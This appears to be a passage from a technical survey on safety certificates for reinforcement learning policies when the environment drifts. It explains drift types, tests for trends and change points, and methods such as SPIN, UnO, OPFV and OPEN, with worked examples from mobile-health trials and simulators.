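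Splitting the log by age would tell these two cases apart. But if the log didn't record the group that grew, a change in who arrives would still look like a change in how people respond. Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real shifts combine several types.

The shape of the change matters too. In *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, Sahu and Wells (2026) distinguish seasonal swings on online platforms from changes in the customer base and changes to the product. Suppose performance follows a yearly cycle between 0.55 and 0.65, with one episode a day. Its steepest slope is about 0.0009 per episode, so a certificate that relied only on a slope limit would have to allow for a loss of 0.43 over 500 episodes, although performance never falls by more than 0.10. A line fitted to the falling half of the year would forecast further losses just as performance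 began to recover. Sudden changes cause the opposite problem, because any limit on s small enough to be useful assumes they don't happen.

The cause of the drift decides whether the log is even relevant to a new policy. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call drift passive when only outside factors cause it, active when the system's own past actions cause it, and hybrid when both do. A robot's motors corrode by themselves and also wear faster when the robot moves vigorously, which is hybrid drift. Formally, drift is passive if a policy's performance in the next episode, given its performance in this one, has the same distribution whichever policy runs in between. The log then shows changes that the candidate would have faced as well. Under active drift it shows changes that the behaviour policy brought about,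 and a more vigorous candidate could wear out the motors much faster than anything in the log would suggest. (OPEN, the estimator that the same paper proposes, forecasts performance under active and hybrid drift.)

### Plotting performance over time

The easiest check is to plot the policy's importance-weighted performance over time. Each reward has to be weighted only by the action-probability ratios up to its own step, since later actions can't affect it. Estimates for single episodes are still very noisy, so one averages them over blocks of episodes.

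In the declining trial, where the policy generated its own data and returns had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of a block of 100 has a standard error of 0.02. The first and last blocks would average about 0.645 and 0.555. The team would probably notice this gap, which is roughly three times its standard error. If the data instead came from another policy, with the weights of 3 and 0.5 from the two-action example and rewards of either 0 or 1, a weighted reward would have a standard deviation of 1.1. The standard error for a block would then be 0.11, and the team could not distinguish a decline of 0.09 from noise.

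It helps to make the plot against more than one measure of time, such as calendar date and days since each person joined. Oralytics is a phone app whose reinforcement learning algorithm decided twice a day whether to prompt dental patients to brush their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, report that the trial recruited about five people every two weeks and followed each for 70 days. At that pace, about 25 people take part at a time, spread evenly over their 70 days. If prompts lose their effect the longer a person takes part, a plot by calendar date will stay flat while newcomers replace those who leave, then drop when recruitment stops. A plot by days since joining would show the decline even while recruitment continues. A seasonal effect would appear in the plot by calendar date but stay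 hidden in the plot by days since joining.

Software faults can look like drift. When the Oralytics service couldn't construct its schedule of prompts, it fell back on sending each prompt with probability 0.5, and database failures triggered this on three days of the trial. The fallback doesn't harm later analysis if the log contains the probability the software actually used. In the two-action example, if the software flips a fair coin between A and B while the log still gives the probabilities as 0.2 and 0.8, the weighted average jumps from 0.70 to 1.45 even though the environment hasn't changed. The error shows up in the weights, which should average about 1 in every block but here average 1.75. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, treat saving these probabilities, along with every update of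 the policy, as part of what the algorithm must do.

A plot of a learning algorithm's own estimates is even easier to misread. The Oralytics algorithm updated its estimate of how much a prompt helps every week. For one type of situation (morning, poor recent brushing, frequent prompts, app unopened the day before), the estimate rose during the trial, as if prompts were becoming effective. Trella and colleagues reran the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no effect in that situation, and similar rises appeared by chance. In two other situations that they highlight, the real pattern differed clearly from the simulated ones. The technique comes from work on HeartSteps, where *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses it to test whether patterns among 91 users were real. Someone with a suspicious performance plot can likewise simulate many logs from a stationary environment and count how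 often a trend that steep appears. The reliability of this test depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

### Testing for a trend

A team that assumes a straight-line trend can test two things, whether the slope differs from zero and whether a line fits at all. For the second, a goodness-of-fit test compares the scatter around the line with the scatter around a more flexible curve. If the flexible curve fits better than noise can explain, the line is wrong. (Returns from successive days of one patient tend to move together, which can make a good line fail this test.)

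With 1,000 returns and a standard deviation of 0.2, a fitted slope has a standard error of about 0.000022 per episode. The real decline of 0.0001 is more than four times that, so the test would almost certainly detect it. But a decline of only about 0.000022 per episode is enough to make the certificate fail on the day of deployment, and a standard 5% test would detect that slope about one time in six. Finding no drift is therefore weak support for this certificate. Even if the fitted slope were exactly zero, the one-sided 95% limit would still allow declines of up to 0.000036 per episode.

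A longer trial helps here. With 2,000 episodes, the same mean of 0.60 and a fitted slope of zero, the limit shrinks to 0.000013, below the roughly 0.000023 that the certificate could tolerate. The team could then defend its certificate on the day of deployment, at a combined error rate of up to 10%, provided the trend is a straight line.

That proviso is hard to check. A test of fit can easily miss a fall in returns over the last 20 episodes, because 20 noisy returns are so little data. A team that tries a line, then a curve, then a seasonal pattern, and reports only the best fit is again testing many candidates on the same data.

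### Testing for a sudden change

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that searches logged data for the date of a change in the optimal Q-function. This function gives the expected discounted return from taking a certain action in a certain state and acting optimally afterwards. For each candidate date, the test estimates the function separately from the data before and after, and measures the gap between the two estimates. The test statistic is the largest gap over all dates, with less weight given to dates near either end. To find how large a gap chance alone can produce, the test recomputes the statistic a couple of thousand times, each time multiplying the prediction errors by random numbers.

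In simulations with 25 or 100 people and a change halfway through, the test mostly kept its false alarms to the intended 5%. It had more difficulty with gradual changes than sudden ones. It also needs enough data on both sides of a candidate date, so Li and colleagues exclude dates near the ends of the data, usually 10% on each side. In a log of 1,000 episodes, that excludes every candidate date in the last 100 episodes, the ones a certificate most depends on.

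This test can also miss changes that invalidate a certificate. Li and colleagues deliberately let the mix of states vary, because it doesn't affect which action is best. But it does affect average performance, so an influx of older patients could invalidate a certificate without triggering the test. The test can also miss changes that make the certified policy perform worse if that policy isn't optimal. Suppose treatment leaves patients in one of two conditions that an optimal policy would handle equally well, but the certified policy handles the second one badly. If more patients end up in the second condition, the certified policy will perform worse even though the optimal Q-function stays the same.

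Li and colleagues applied the test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training. Each week for 26 weeks, interns were randomly assigned, with probability 1/4, to receive messages encouraging physical activity. Using the first 22 weeks of data, the test found a change among 141 interns in emergency medicine and none among 125 in family practice. Among 211 in pediatrics, the evidence for a change grew and then faded as the test reached further back. Li and colleagues infer that there were at least two changes, and that conditions after the later one resembled those before the earlier one. In that case, the two changes can cancel out when everything before a date is compared with everything after it.

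They used the remaining four weeks to estimate how acting on the test's result would affect daily step counts. In emergency medicine, a policy learned only from the data after the detected change yielded about 130 to 170 more steps a day than one learned from all 22 weeks. In pediatrics it yielded about 40 to 110 fewer, because it was learned without older data that had become relevant again. Nobody deployed these policies, so the step counts are estimates.

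### Telling active drift from passive drift

To test whether drift is passive, one can estimate the weighted performance of a single reference policy throughout the log and compare how fast it changes in periods when different policies were running. If it falls by 0.03 in every month of heavy prompting and stays level in months of light prompting, the prompting is probably causing the decline.

Most logs don't allow this comparison. If heavy prompting ran in winter and light prompting in spring, the season explains the difference equally well. It helps to alternate the policies in random order, or to run them at the same time on separate people or machines. Even then, wear from one month can show up in the next, and people in different groups may influence one another. If the policies were too similar, finding no difference is only weak evidence that the choice of policy has no effect.

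HeartSteps illustrates the last problem. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) reports that in the first HeartSteps study, the app sent a suggestion with a fixed probability of 0.6 whenever a participant was available. Someone available at all five times a day for six weeks would get 126 suggestions on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. Equally available people therefore got nearly the same number of suggestions, so it is hard to tell from the data whether people tired of the suggestions (active drift) or of the whole study (passive drift).

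Learning policies make this worse, because they stop trying actions that seem inferior, and the log then contains no fresh evidence about them. Sahu and Wells work out the price of keeping such evidence current for one-step decisions with K options. Let L be the most that an option's average reward can change over the whole period, and suppose rewards change at a limited rate. To keep the confidence intervals for current differences no wider than w, the system must in the worst case give up extra reward of the order of

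K × (1/w²) × (1 + L/w),

ignoring logarithmic factors. An interval of width w takes about 1/w² samples of each option, and the samples go stale after a fraction w/L of the period, so the system has to collect them again about L/w times. When drift dominates, halving the width costs eight times as much. The cost remains even if the same option is best throughout. For a certificate that compares a new policy with the old one, this means that somebody has to keep paying to try the old one's actions.

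### Drift in systems that people have used

The first HeartSteps trial provides one of the clearest field measurements of a changing environment. At the start, a suggestion raised a person's step count over the next half hour by 66%, or 167 steps. The effect then faded, and its average over the six weeks was 14%, or 35 steps. The app chose at random with fixed probabilities, so no learning algorithm was changing its behaviour during the trial. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a randomised trial with 93 participants from a student population, also found a positive effect on steps that decreased with time. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) designed a reinforcement learning algorithm for the app and made it tolerate non-stationarity partly because of the fading effect.

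Designers also change the environment on purpose, though the dates of these changes are at least known. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that the target population, the technology and the content of the messages all changed across four deployments of HeartSteps. Even if the environment was stable within each deployment, a safety certificate from one would have needed a new argument to cover the next.

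Sliding-window intervals failed Liu and colleagues' test on recommendation logs from MovieLens, which is the nearest thing to a broken guarantee on real data. Shimizu and colleagues give music streaming as an example of periodic change, since listeners want different songs at weekends.

None of this shows a certified policy failing in the field. The trials measured real people but involved no safety certificates, and the MovieLens test evaluated policies that nobody deployed. Most demonstrations that drift breaks a guarantee, such as those of Wang and colleagues, use simulators. There appears to be no published case of a deployed policy violating a formal certificate because of drift. That is only mildly reassuring, because finding one would require deploying a certified policy and continuing to measure its performance.

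The table matches each kind of drift to a method that allows for it, along with the assumption that the method still needs.

| Kind of drift | Method | What still has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats within every episode | Ordinary certificate, with time included in the state | New episodes follow the same course |
| Smooth, passive | Recent window with a deduction for slope, or a forecast from a fitted trend | The slope stays under its limit, or the trend continues |
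| Periodic, passive | Calendar weights from Shimizu and colleagues | Matching dates are alike, or a model captures the difference |
| Sudden, at known dates | Old model plus fresh data, as in Liu and colleagues | Nothing has changed since the fresh data |
| Sudden, at unknown dates | Only data since the last change that the test of Li and colleagues finds | The test missed no recent change, and no new one follows |
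| Change in who arrives | Group results reweighted to the new proportions | Each group responds as before |
| Active or hybrid | OPEN, from the 2023 paper by Chandak and colleagues | Each policy's effect on later performance follows a fixed pattern |
| Unknown shape, limited size | Worst case within a radius ρ, as in Wang and colleagues | The future environment lies within ρ |

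## Testing a policy on its forecast performance

When drift is smooth and passive, a team can fit a trend to a policy's past performance and test the policy on the performance that trend predicts. In the 1,000-episode trial with declining returns, the average return was 0.60, but a fitted line would have predicted a return near the true value of 0.55 on the day of deployment.

Chandak and colleagues built a safety test on this idea in the 2020 paper that contains the Lipschitz theorem. They call the method SPIN, for safe policy improvement in non-stationary settings. Its goal is

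Pr(J(a(D), k + h) ≥ J(π_safe, k + h)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is again the returned policy and J its performance in the given episode. The guarantee concerns a future episode, k + h, and compares the new policy with the safe policy in that same episode. Nobody knows how well the safe policy will do by then either, so SPIN has to forecast both. The guarantee sets no minimum performance. If an illness makes every dosing rule work badly, a new rule that does slightly less badly than the doctor's still satisfies it.

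SPIN otherwise follows the Seldonian procedure, with separate data for the candidate search and the safety test.

### From logged episodes to a forecast

SPIN first uses importance weighting to make a noisy estimate of what the policy would have earned in each logged episode. This requires the behaviour policy to have given every action at least some fixed minimum probability. SPIN then fits a curve to the estimates by least squares and evaluates the curve at episode k + h.

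The analyst chooses which curves to allow. Allowing only a horizontal line gives the ordinary average, and therefore the ordinary stationary test. Chandak and colleagues use a Fourier basis, which is a constant plus sine and cosine waves of several frequencies. Weighted sums of these waves can follow many smooth curves, but they repeat, so the analyst must choose the period carefully. If the longest wave is exactly as long as the log, the forecast for episode k + h is the fitted value for episode h, which makes no sense for a motor that is wearing out.

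A straight line is easier to follow by hand. Suppose the log has five episodes and the new policy would run in episode 7, so k = 5 and h = 2.

| Estimated performance in episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Forecast for episode 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate policy | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.392 |
| Safe policy | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.488 |

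The candidate's best-fitting line falls by 0.052 per episode and passes through 0.60 at episode 3. Four episodes later it reaches 0.60 − 4 × 0.052 = 0.392. The safe policy's line falls by only 0.003 per episode and reaches 0.488. Someone who compared only the averages would pick the candidate, even though the safe policy has the higher forecast.

The forecast is also a weighted sum of the five estimates, with weights of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The first two weights are negative, so a policy's forecast improves if it did worse in episodes 1 and 2. This is because, for a given result in episode 5, a worse start means a steeper climb.

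Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, had already used such forecasts to search for policies. Their method, Prognosticator, repeatedly adjusts a policy's parameters to raise the forecast. They likewise found that making a policy perform worse on some past episodes can improve its future performance. In three simulated problems, Prognosticator performed better under drift than two methods that adapt only after a change appears in the data. But Prognosticator gives no margin of error, and the SPIN paper says it would be irresponsible to use it where safety is critical.

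Extrapolation makes a margin of error especially important because it increases variance. With equally noisy estimates, the five-episode forecast has nine times the variance of the average. The increase is smaller for a long log and a short horizon. With 1,000 episodes and a standard deviation of 0.2, a straight-line forecast has twice the standard error of the average for the day of deployment and 3.6 times for 500 episodes later. Under the normal approximation, the margins subtracted from these forecasts at δ = 0.05 are 0.021 and 0.038.

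A limit of 0.0001 on the slope would require deductions of 0.033 and 0.083 under the same approximation. The forecast requires smaller deductions because it estimates the slope instead of assuming the worst slope within the limit. It also gets more precise as the log gets longer, whereas under a slope limit the oldest episodes eventually become useless. Both advantages depend on the assumption that old and new episodes lie on the same curve.

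(One could instead forecast the environment itself and then choose a policy for it. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this, but it assumes that the system observes, with some noise, a parameter that fully describes the drift.)

### Simulating other histories with the wild bootstrap

The margin of error for such a forecast is hard to calculate. The environment went through its changes only once, perhaps with a single episode under each set of conditions. Importance weighting produces skewed errors, with an occasional enormous value. If several behaviour policies produced the log, some episodes will also give much noisier estimates than others. The textbook interval for a fitted line may therefore not be valid, because it assumes normal errors with equal variance.

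SPIN uses the wild bootstrap, a technique from econometrics that makes artificial histories out of the real one. For each episode, it takes the residual, which is the estimate minus the fitted value, and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to reverse its sign. It adds the residuals back to the fitted trend, fits a new curve and makes a new forecast. Here is one draw for the candidate:

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
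|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.540 | 0.500 |
| Fitted line | 0.704 | 0.652 | 0.600 | 0.548 | 0.496 |
| Residual | −0.004 | +0.008 | 0 | −0.008 | +0.004 |
| Coin | keep | flip | keep | flip | keep |
| Artificial estimate | 0.700 | 0.644 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.500 |

A line fitted to the artificial estimates falls a little more slowly and predicts 0.405 instead of 0.392. Repeating the procedure a few hundred times shows how much the forecast could vary by chance alone.

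In the safety test, SPIN also adjusts for how noisy each artificial history is. It divides the change in the forecast (0.0128 in this draw) by a standard error computed from that draw's own residuals (0.0041), which gives a ratio of 3.1. No draw gives a larger ratio, and five episodes allow so few sign patterns that the largest ratio is also the 97.5% point. The original forecast has a standard error of 0.0069, so the candidate's lower bound is 0.392 − 3.1 × 0.0069 = 0.371.

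To pass, a candidate's lower bound must exceed the safe policy's upper bound. Each bound may fail with probability δ/2, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most δ, and if both are right the candidate really is better. In the example, the candidate's lower bound of 0.371 is already below the safe policy's central forecast of 0.488, so the candidate fails. (As printed, the paper's pseudocode halves δ a second time, which would make the test stricter than the text describes.)

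Flipping signs keeps every residual at its own episode and original size, so noisy episodes stay noisy. Other versions of the bootstrap make assumptions that don't fit the problem. Shuffling residuals between episodes assumes that all episodes are equally noisy, resampling pairs of times and estimates treats the episode number as random, and resampling blocks of consecutive episodes assumes a stationary process.

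The wild bootstrap can only reuse errors already in the log. If importance weights can reach 27 but no episode with a weight that large has occurred yet, none of the artificial histories will contain one. The coin also makes positive and negative errors equally likely, although the real errors may be heavily skewed. These problems shrink as data accumulate, but the interval could easily be too narrow for a long-horizon policy with a short log.

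SPIN searches for the candidate policy with the highest lower bound, since that policy is the most likely to pass. It also gives a bonus to policies that keep some randomness in their actions, because a policy that passes will produce the next batch of data. If that policy almost always took the same action, the importance weights for later candidates would become enormous.

### SPIN in two simulators

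Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in simulations of a recommender system and a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the recommender, the user's interest in each product followed a seasonal cycle. The safe policy was close to optimal for the first episode. The algorithms could replace the policy every two, four, six or eight episodes, with δ = 0.05. They evaluated each candidate policy by its average forecast performance over the episodes until the next update.

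The comparison was an earlier Seldonian algorithm that puts confidence intervals around average past performance. A third version used forecasts but deployed every candidate without a safety test. The recommender results at four drift speeds (0 means no drift) were as follows.

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
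| Safety violations, test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Safety violations, forecast with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Improvement over safe policy, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Improvement over safe policy, test that ignores drift | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Improvement over safe policy, forecast with no safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

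The test that ignores drift did worst at the slowest non-zero drift speed, where it broke the requirement about four times as often as permitted. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast drift makes past performance fluctuate more. This widens the intervals around the averages, so fewer candidates pass and the safe policy usually stays in place.

The five-episode example shows the same effect. If we compare the averages using ordinary t-intervals at δ/2 = 0.025, the candidate's lower bound is 0.498 and the safe policy's upper bound is 0.520. The candidate narrowly fails because the test treats its steep decline as noise, which widens its interval. If we make the decline 40% gentler, so that the estimates run from 0.66 to 0.54, the average is still 0.60 but the lower bound rises to 0.539, and the candidate passes. Its forecast for episode 7 is 0.475, however, which is still below the safe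 policy's 0.488. Slow enough drift would do no harm over so short a horizon, so the danger is greatest at intermediate rates of decline, which are too gentle to widen the interval enough for the candidate to fail but steep enough to make the policy unsafe.

At speed 0, where the environment doesn't change, neither SPIN nor the comparison algorithm broke the requirement, but SPIN achieved 27% less improvement (0.62 against 0.85) because it used some of its data to estimate a trend that wasn't there. At the other speeds, it achieved two to three times as much improvement as the comparison algorithm. An operator may reasonably prefer the simpler test, but only if very sure that the environment is stable, because the simpler test goes wrong under slow drift, which is the easiest kind to mistake for stability.

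Each entry in the table averages over 1,000 randomly chosen settings of the algorithm's hyperparameters, such as the number of waves and the time between updates, with ten runs per setting. Chandak and colleagues reported averages because a user is unlikely to match the result from the best setting. In some settings, the basis couldn't reproduce the true trend, as would often happen in practice. But the averages don't show how the violations were distributed across settings. A rate of 6.6% could mean that every setting was slightly above the target, or that most were safe and a few were far above it. The difference matters to an operator, who has to choose one setting.

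The rates of 6.4% and 6.6% are probably not due to chance. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is at most about a quarter of a percentage point if the runs are independent. So SPIN came close to its 5% target but missed it at the two higher speeds. Using 75% of the data to find candidates and 25% to test them, instead of half for each, lowered the rates to 5.1% and 5.4%, but it also reduced the improvement because fewer candidates could pass. Searching for the policy with the highest forecast, instead of the highest lower bound, left the rates roughly the same, so the safety test seems to be the main thing keeping them low.

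The diabetes experiment was harder for SPIN. The simulated patient's insulin sensitivity and glucose absorption moved back and forth between two known configurations. These parameters enter nonlinear equations, so the policies' performance didn't necessarily follow any curve in the Fourier basis. Each episode was one day, and the algorithm tuned two numbers in the standard rule for the dose before a meal:

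dose = (current glucose − target glucose)/CF + meal size/CR.

CF determines how much insulin the patient takes to correct high blood sugar, and CR determines how much they take to cover the meal. SPIN's violation rate again stayed near 5%, while the comparison algorithm's rate rose well above its target when the patient's body was changing. Both achieved similar average improvements, apparently because the comparison algorithm's better policies made up for its unsafe ones, so average improvement alone would not have shown the difference in safety. The experiment used only one run per hyperparameter setting, and Chandak and colleagues had to estimate the violation rate from observed returns because they couldn't calculate the policies' true performance.

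Both experiments used drift that goes back and forth, which suits a basis made of waves, so they provide less evidence about a steady decline. Chandak and colleagues also warn that real drift may not resemble the drift in their simulators.

### How much of the guarantee is proved

Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches 1 − δ as the number of episodes grows without limit. The theorem doesn't establish how many episodes are needed for good enough coverage. SPIN is therefore quasi-Seldonian, meaning that its intended guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

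The proof also assumes that the Fourier basis describes the policy's performance exactly, both in the log and in episode k + h. Since the number of waves stays fixed while the log grows, performance has to follow a global pattern, such as a cycle. A motor that wears out and never recovers doesn't fit this assumption, even if a long wave matches its decline well enough for a few months. Jumps don't fit it either, so the method doesn't protect against them.

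In a blog post about SPIN, Chandak and colleagues ask whether goodness-of-fit tests could warn the user when the smoothness assumption fails. But such tests can easily miss a recent change. Chandak and colleagues also ask what smooth performance implies about the environment. Engineers and doctors usually know how quickly a part wears or a patient changes, but without an answer to this second question, they can't easily use that knowledge to justify a particular performance curve.

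The noise around the trend must be independent from one episode to the next. If a patient's infection lasts ten days, ten residuals will tend to have the same sign, but the bootstrap flips their signs independently, which makes the interval too narrow.

SPIN also reuses its test data. Each safety test should use fresh episodes, but SPIN updates every two to eight episodes and sets aside half the data for testing, which leaves only one to four new episodes per test. It therefore adds them to the test episodes from previous rounds. Those earlier episodes have already influenced which policies ran, and so which data came later, which means successive tests aren't independent. Chandak and colleagues call the resulting error negligible compared with the error from falsely assuming stationarity. That may be true, but their experiments don't show how much of the excess over 5% comes from each of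 reused data, short logs and badly fitting curves.

Even with fresh data every time, δ would apply to each update separately. If every candidate were unsafe and had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing in 20 independent tests would be 64%.

Finally, SPIN assumes passive drift, so it can't account for changes that the candidate itself would cause.

### Forecasting the whole distribution of returns

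A policy can perform well on average and still fail disastrously on rare occasions. A dosing policy that returns 0.60 every day has the same average return as one that returns about 0.63 on 19 days out of 20 and zero on the other. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes, is one measure that distinguishes them. For the worst 5%, it is 0.60 for the first policy and zero for the second.

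*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) estimates the whole distribution of a new policy's returns, from which one can calculate measures such as CVaR, the median and the variance. To estimate the probability that the policy returns ν or less, the paper's estimator, UnO, adds up the importance weights of all logged episodes that returned ν or less and divides by the total number of episodes. If 40 of 1,000 episodes returned 0.2 or less, and each of those 40 has a weight of 0.5, the estimated probability is 0.02.

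UnO then puts a confidence interval around this probability at several values of ν, with failure probabilities that add up to at most δ. The probability of returning ν or less can't decrease as ν rises, so the intervals also limit the probability between those values, forming a band. To bound CVaR, UnO finds the distribution inside the band with the lowest CVaR, and the same approach works for other measures. Because all the bounds come from one band, they all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

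In a stationary environment, the coverage is guaranteed for any number of episodes. It is also guaranteed after a jump if the user can supply a limit ε, valid for every ν, on how much the jump changes the probability that the return is ν or less. UnO then widens the band by ε on each side.

Widening the band by ε can leave a useful bound on average performance but make the bound on tail risk useless. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05. The lower bound on the average falls by at most 0.05. But the widened band also allows a 5% chance of the worst possible return, so the lower bound on CVaR for the worst 5% of episodes drops to zero, regardless of the data. To certify a tail measure this way, the analyst needs an ε much smaller than the tail's probability.

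For smooth drift, UnO fits a trend to the estimated probability at each chosen return, forecasts it for the future episode and computes the interval with the wild bootstrap. This assumes that the probability of every possible return follows a curve in the basis, a stronger assumption than SPIN's because an average can stay steady while the tail gets worse. The interval's coverage is approximate, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

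Chandak and colleagues tried this on a recommender with five items and drifting rewards. They collected 1,000 episodes with a policy that chose items at random, then used UnO to predict the distribution of returns for a near-optimal policy in episode 1,001. Without drift, the ordinary band and the forecast band both approximately contained the true distribution, and the ordinary band was narrower. With drift, the ordinary band missed parts of the true distribution, while the forecast band was more accurate and grew wider as the drift got faster. These results are encouraging, but the forecast reached only one episode ahead, and each setting had 30 trials.

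UnO can therefore supply a certificate for a stationary environment or a change of limited size, but only an approximate one for smooth drift. It evaluates a given policy, and the 2021 paper leaves policy improvement to future work. A team could still use its bounds in a safety test like SPIN's and require, for example, that the candidate policy's worst 5% of days be better than the safe policy's worst 5%.

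### Forecasting from recurring dates

Extrapolating a trend gives a poor forecast for next December if December differs sharply from November every year. OPFV, a 2025 method by Shimizu and colleagues, relies on matching calendar dates instead. Its performance depends heavily on how finely one divides the calendar.

With 1,000 entries spread over a year, dividing the year into eight seasons leaves about 125 matching entries for a target date, while matching the exact day leaves about three. A finer division usually reduces bias because the matching entries are more like the target date, but it makes the estimate noisier because there are fewer of them. OPFV can choose the division by minimising estimated squared bias plus variance. It estimates the bias of a coarse division by comparing the result with that of the finest division available. Both results come from the same past log, so the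 comparison can't detect a difference between last December and next December.

In simulations with one year of data, Shimizu and colleagues predicted a policy's value in each of the next year's eight seasons. OPFV followed the seasonal changes much better than Prognosticator, which made large errors in some seasons. When the calendar contributed little to rewards (a weight of 0.2 or less), all the methods did about equally well. The comparison is a bit unfair to Prognosticator because rewards in these simulations jump whenever the season changes. Shimizu and colleagues describe Prognosticator as a method for abrupt changes, but its own paper says it needs performance to change smoothly.

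They also used the method to learn policies from KuaiRec, a set of logs from the video app Kuaishou. They trained on one month of data from the summer of 2020 and evaluated on the next. The reward was the fraction of a video that people watched, which can exceed 1 because people replay videos. The tuned version of OPFV reached an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for Prognosticator and 1.48 for a reward model that ignores drift. But over ten runs, the standard deviations were 0.63 for OPFV and 0.31 for the reward model. If the runs were independent, OPFV's lead of 0.19 over the reward model is smaller than the standard error of about 0.22, so this is weak evidence that OPFV learns better policies on real data.

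OPFV gives an estimate without a confidence bound. An interval around the weighted average would account only for noise in the log, not for any difference between the target date and the matching dates.

Two papers from late 2025 treat forecasting and certification separately. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) presents FORL, which combines a general-purpose time-series forecaster with a generative model to correct observations that have shifted by an unknown, changing amount. FORL outperformed the methods it was compared with on several benchmarks, but it assumes that drift adds an offset to each observation, as when a sensor reads too high. The paper reports performance gains without a bound on future harm.

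*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a policy abstain in some cases, leaves those cases to the existing policy, and deploys the combination only if a lower bound shows an improvement. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, the method deployed a worse policy at most 5% of the time. But the bound isn't tied to a particular episode, so under drift the method could approve a declining policy, as the five-episode averages did.

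## When the policy itself changes the environment

SPIN's forecasts are reliable only if the choice of policy doesn't affect the drift. In the paper that introduces OPEN, Chandak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy robot that does one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a return of 8, and running earns 10 because it finishes sooner. But running also wears out the motors, which reduces all later returns for both walking and running.

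Suppose each day of running multiplies all later returns by 0.95. A robot that always runs earns 10 on the first day and 9.50 on the second. By day 6 it earns 7.74, less than the 8 a day earned by a robot that always walks. The running robot's total stays slightly ahead through day 10, but after 20 days it has earned about 128, against 160 for the walking robot.

Running earns 25% more than walking on any given day, whatever state the motors are in, so comparing the two actions on a single day never reveals the problem. A method that keeps switching to whichever policy is currently best will therefore run every day and worsen the damage.

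### A certificate from robots that mostly walk

Suppose a factory logs the first five days of 5,000 new robots, each of which runs with probability 0.1 each day and otherwise walks. The factory evaluates a policy that always runs by giving each logged run an importance weight of 10 and each walk a weight of zero. The motors have hardly worn, so the weighted average reward is about 9.90 a day. If we count each robot as one observation, the normal approximation gives a lower bound of about 9.6 at δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality is more conservative but still gives about 8.2, so the factory could certify that running beats walking. But a new robot that always runs drops below 9.6 on its second day and averages 6.4 over 20 days.

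Fitting a trend doesn't help much. In the log, running performance falls by only about 0.05 a day, because the robots run on one day in ten. Extending that trend to day 20 gives a prediction of about 9.05, but a robot that always runs would earn 3.8.

The error can also go the other way. If the logged robots had mostly run, the estimated performance of walking would fall throughout the log, even though walking does no damage.

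### Treating wear as part of the state

As with the six-week HeartSteps episodes, one can make the environment stationary by treating the robot's whole working life as one episode and adding motor wear to the state. This could work for a factory that logs many robots over their whole lives. But 20 consecutive days of running would have an importance weight of 10²⁰, and no log of a feasible size would contain a robot that had done it.

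A deployed agent often has only one history to learn from. Chandak and colleagues give the example of public health, which evolves in response to past treatments, and nobody can go back and sample a different history. Some methods learn from a single endless episode, but they assume ergodicity, which implies that the system can always return to any state. This assumption fails when changes are irreversible, as when a motor wears out.

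The wear may also be unobserved. Inferring a hidden variable from another policy's logs is often impossible without further assumptions, even in a stationary environment. A forecast of the wear also wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show how well each policy performs at levels of wear that haven't occurred yet. Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about performance itself.

### How OPEN works

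Let M_i be the environment in episode i, J_i(π) the performance of policy π in it, and π′ the policy that actually runs in that episode. OPEN assumes that

Pr(J_{i+1}(π) | M_i; π′) = Pr(J_{i+1}(π) | J_i(π); π′).

The environment can change, but the rule that governs how performance changes has to stay fixed. A policy's current performance also has to capture everything about the environment that affects its next performance. The toy robot satisfies both conditions. Suppose running would earn 9 today. Tomorrow, running will earn 8.55 if the robot runs today and 9 if it walks today.

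One past value isn't always enough. If performance oscillates, it passes through the same value while rising and while falling, so the general version of the assumption uses several past values. But adding more past values doesn't help when a motor degrades with no visible effect until it breaks. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails in this case, which is unfortunate because a safety certificate should cover sudden breakdowns.

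Like SPIN, OPEN first uses importance weights to estimate the policy's performance in each logged episode. It must then estimate how that performance would change if the policy itself were running, even though a different policy produced the log. It does this with a second importance weight, which covers the actions in the preceding episode.

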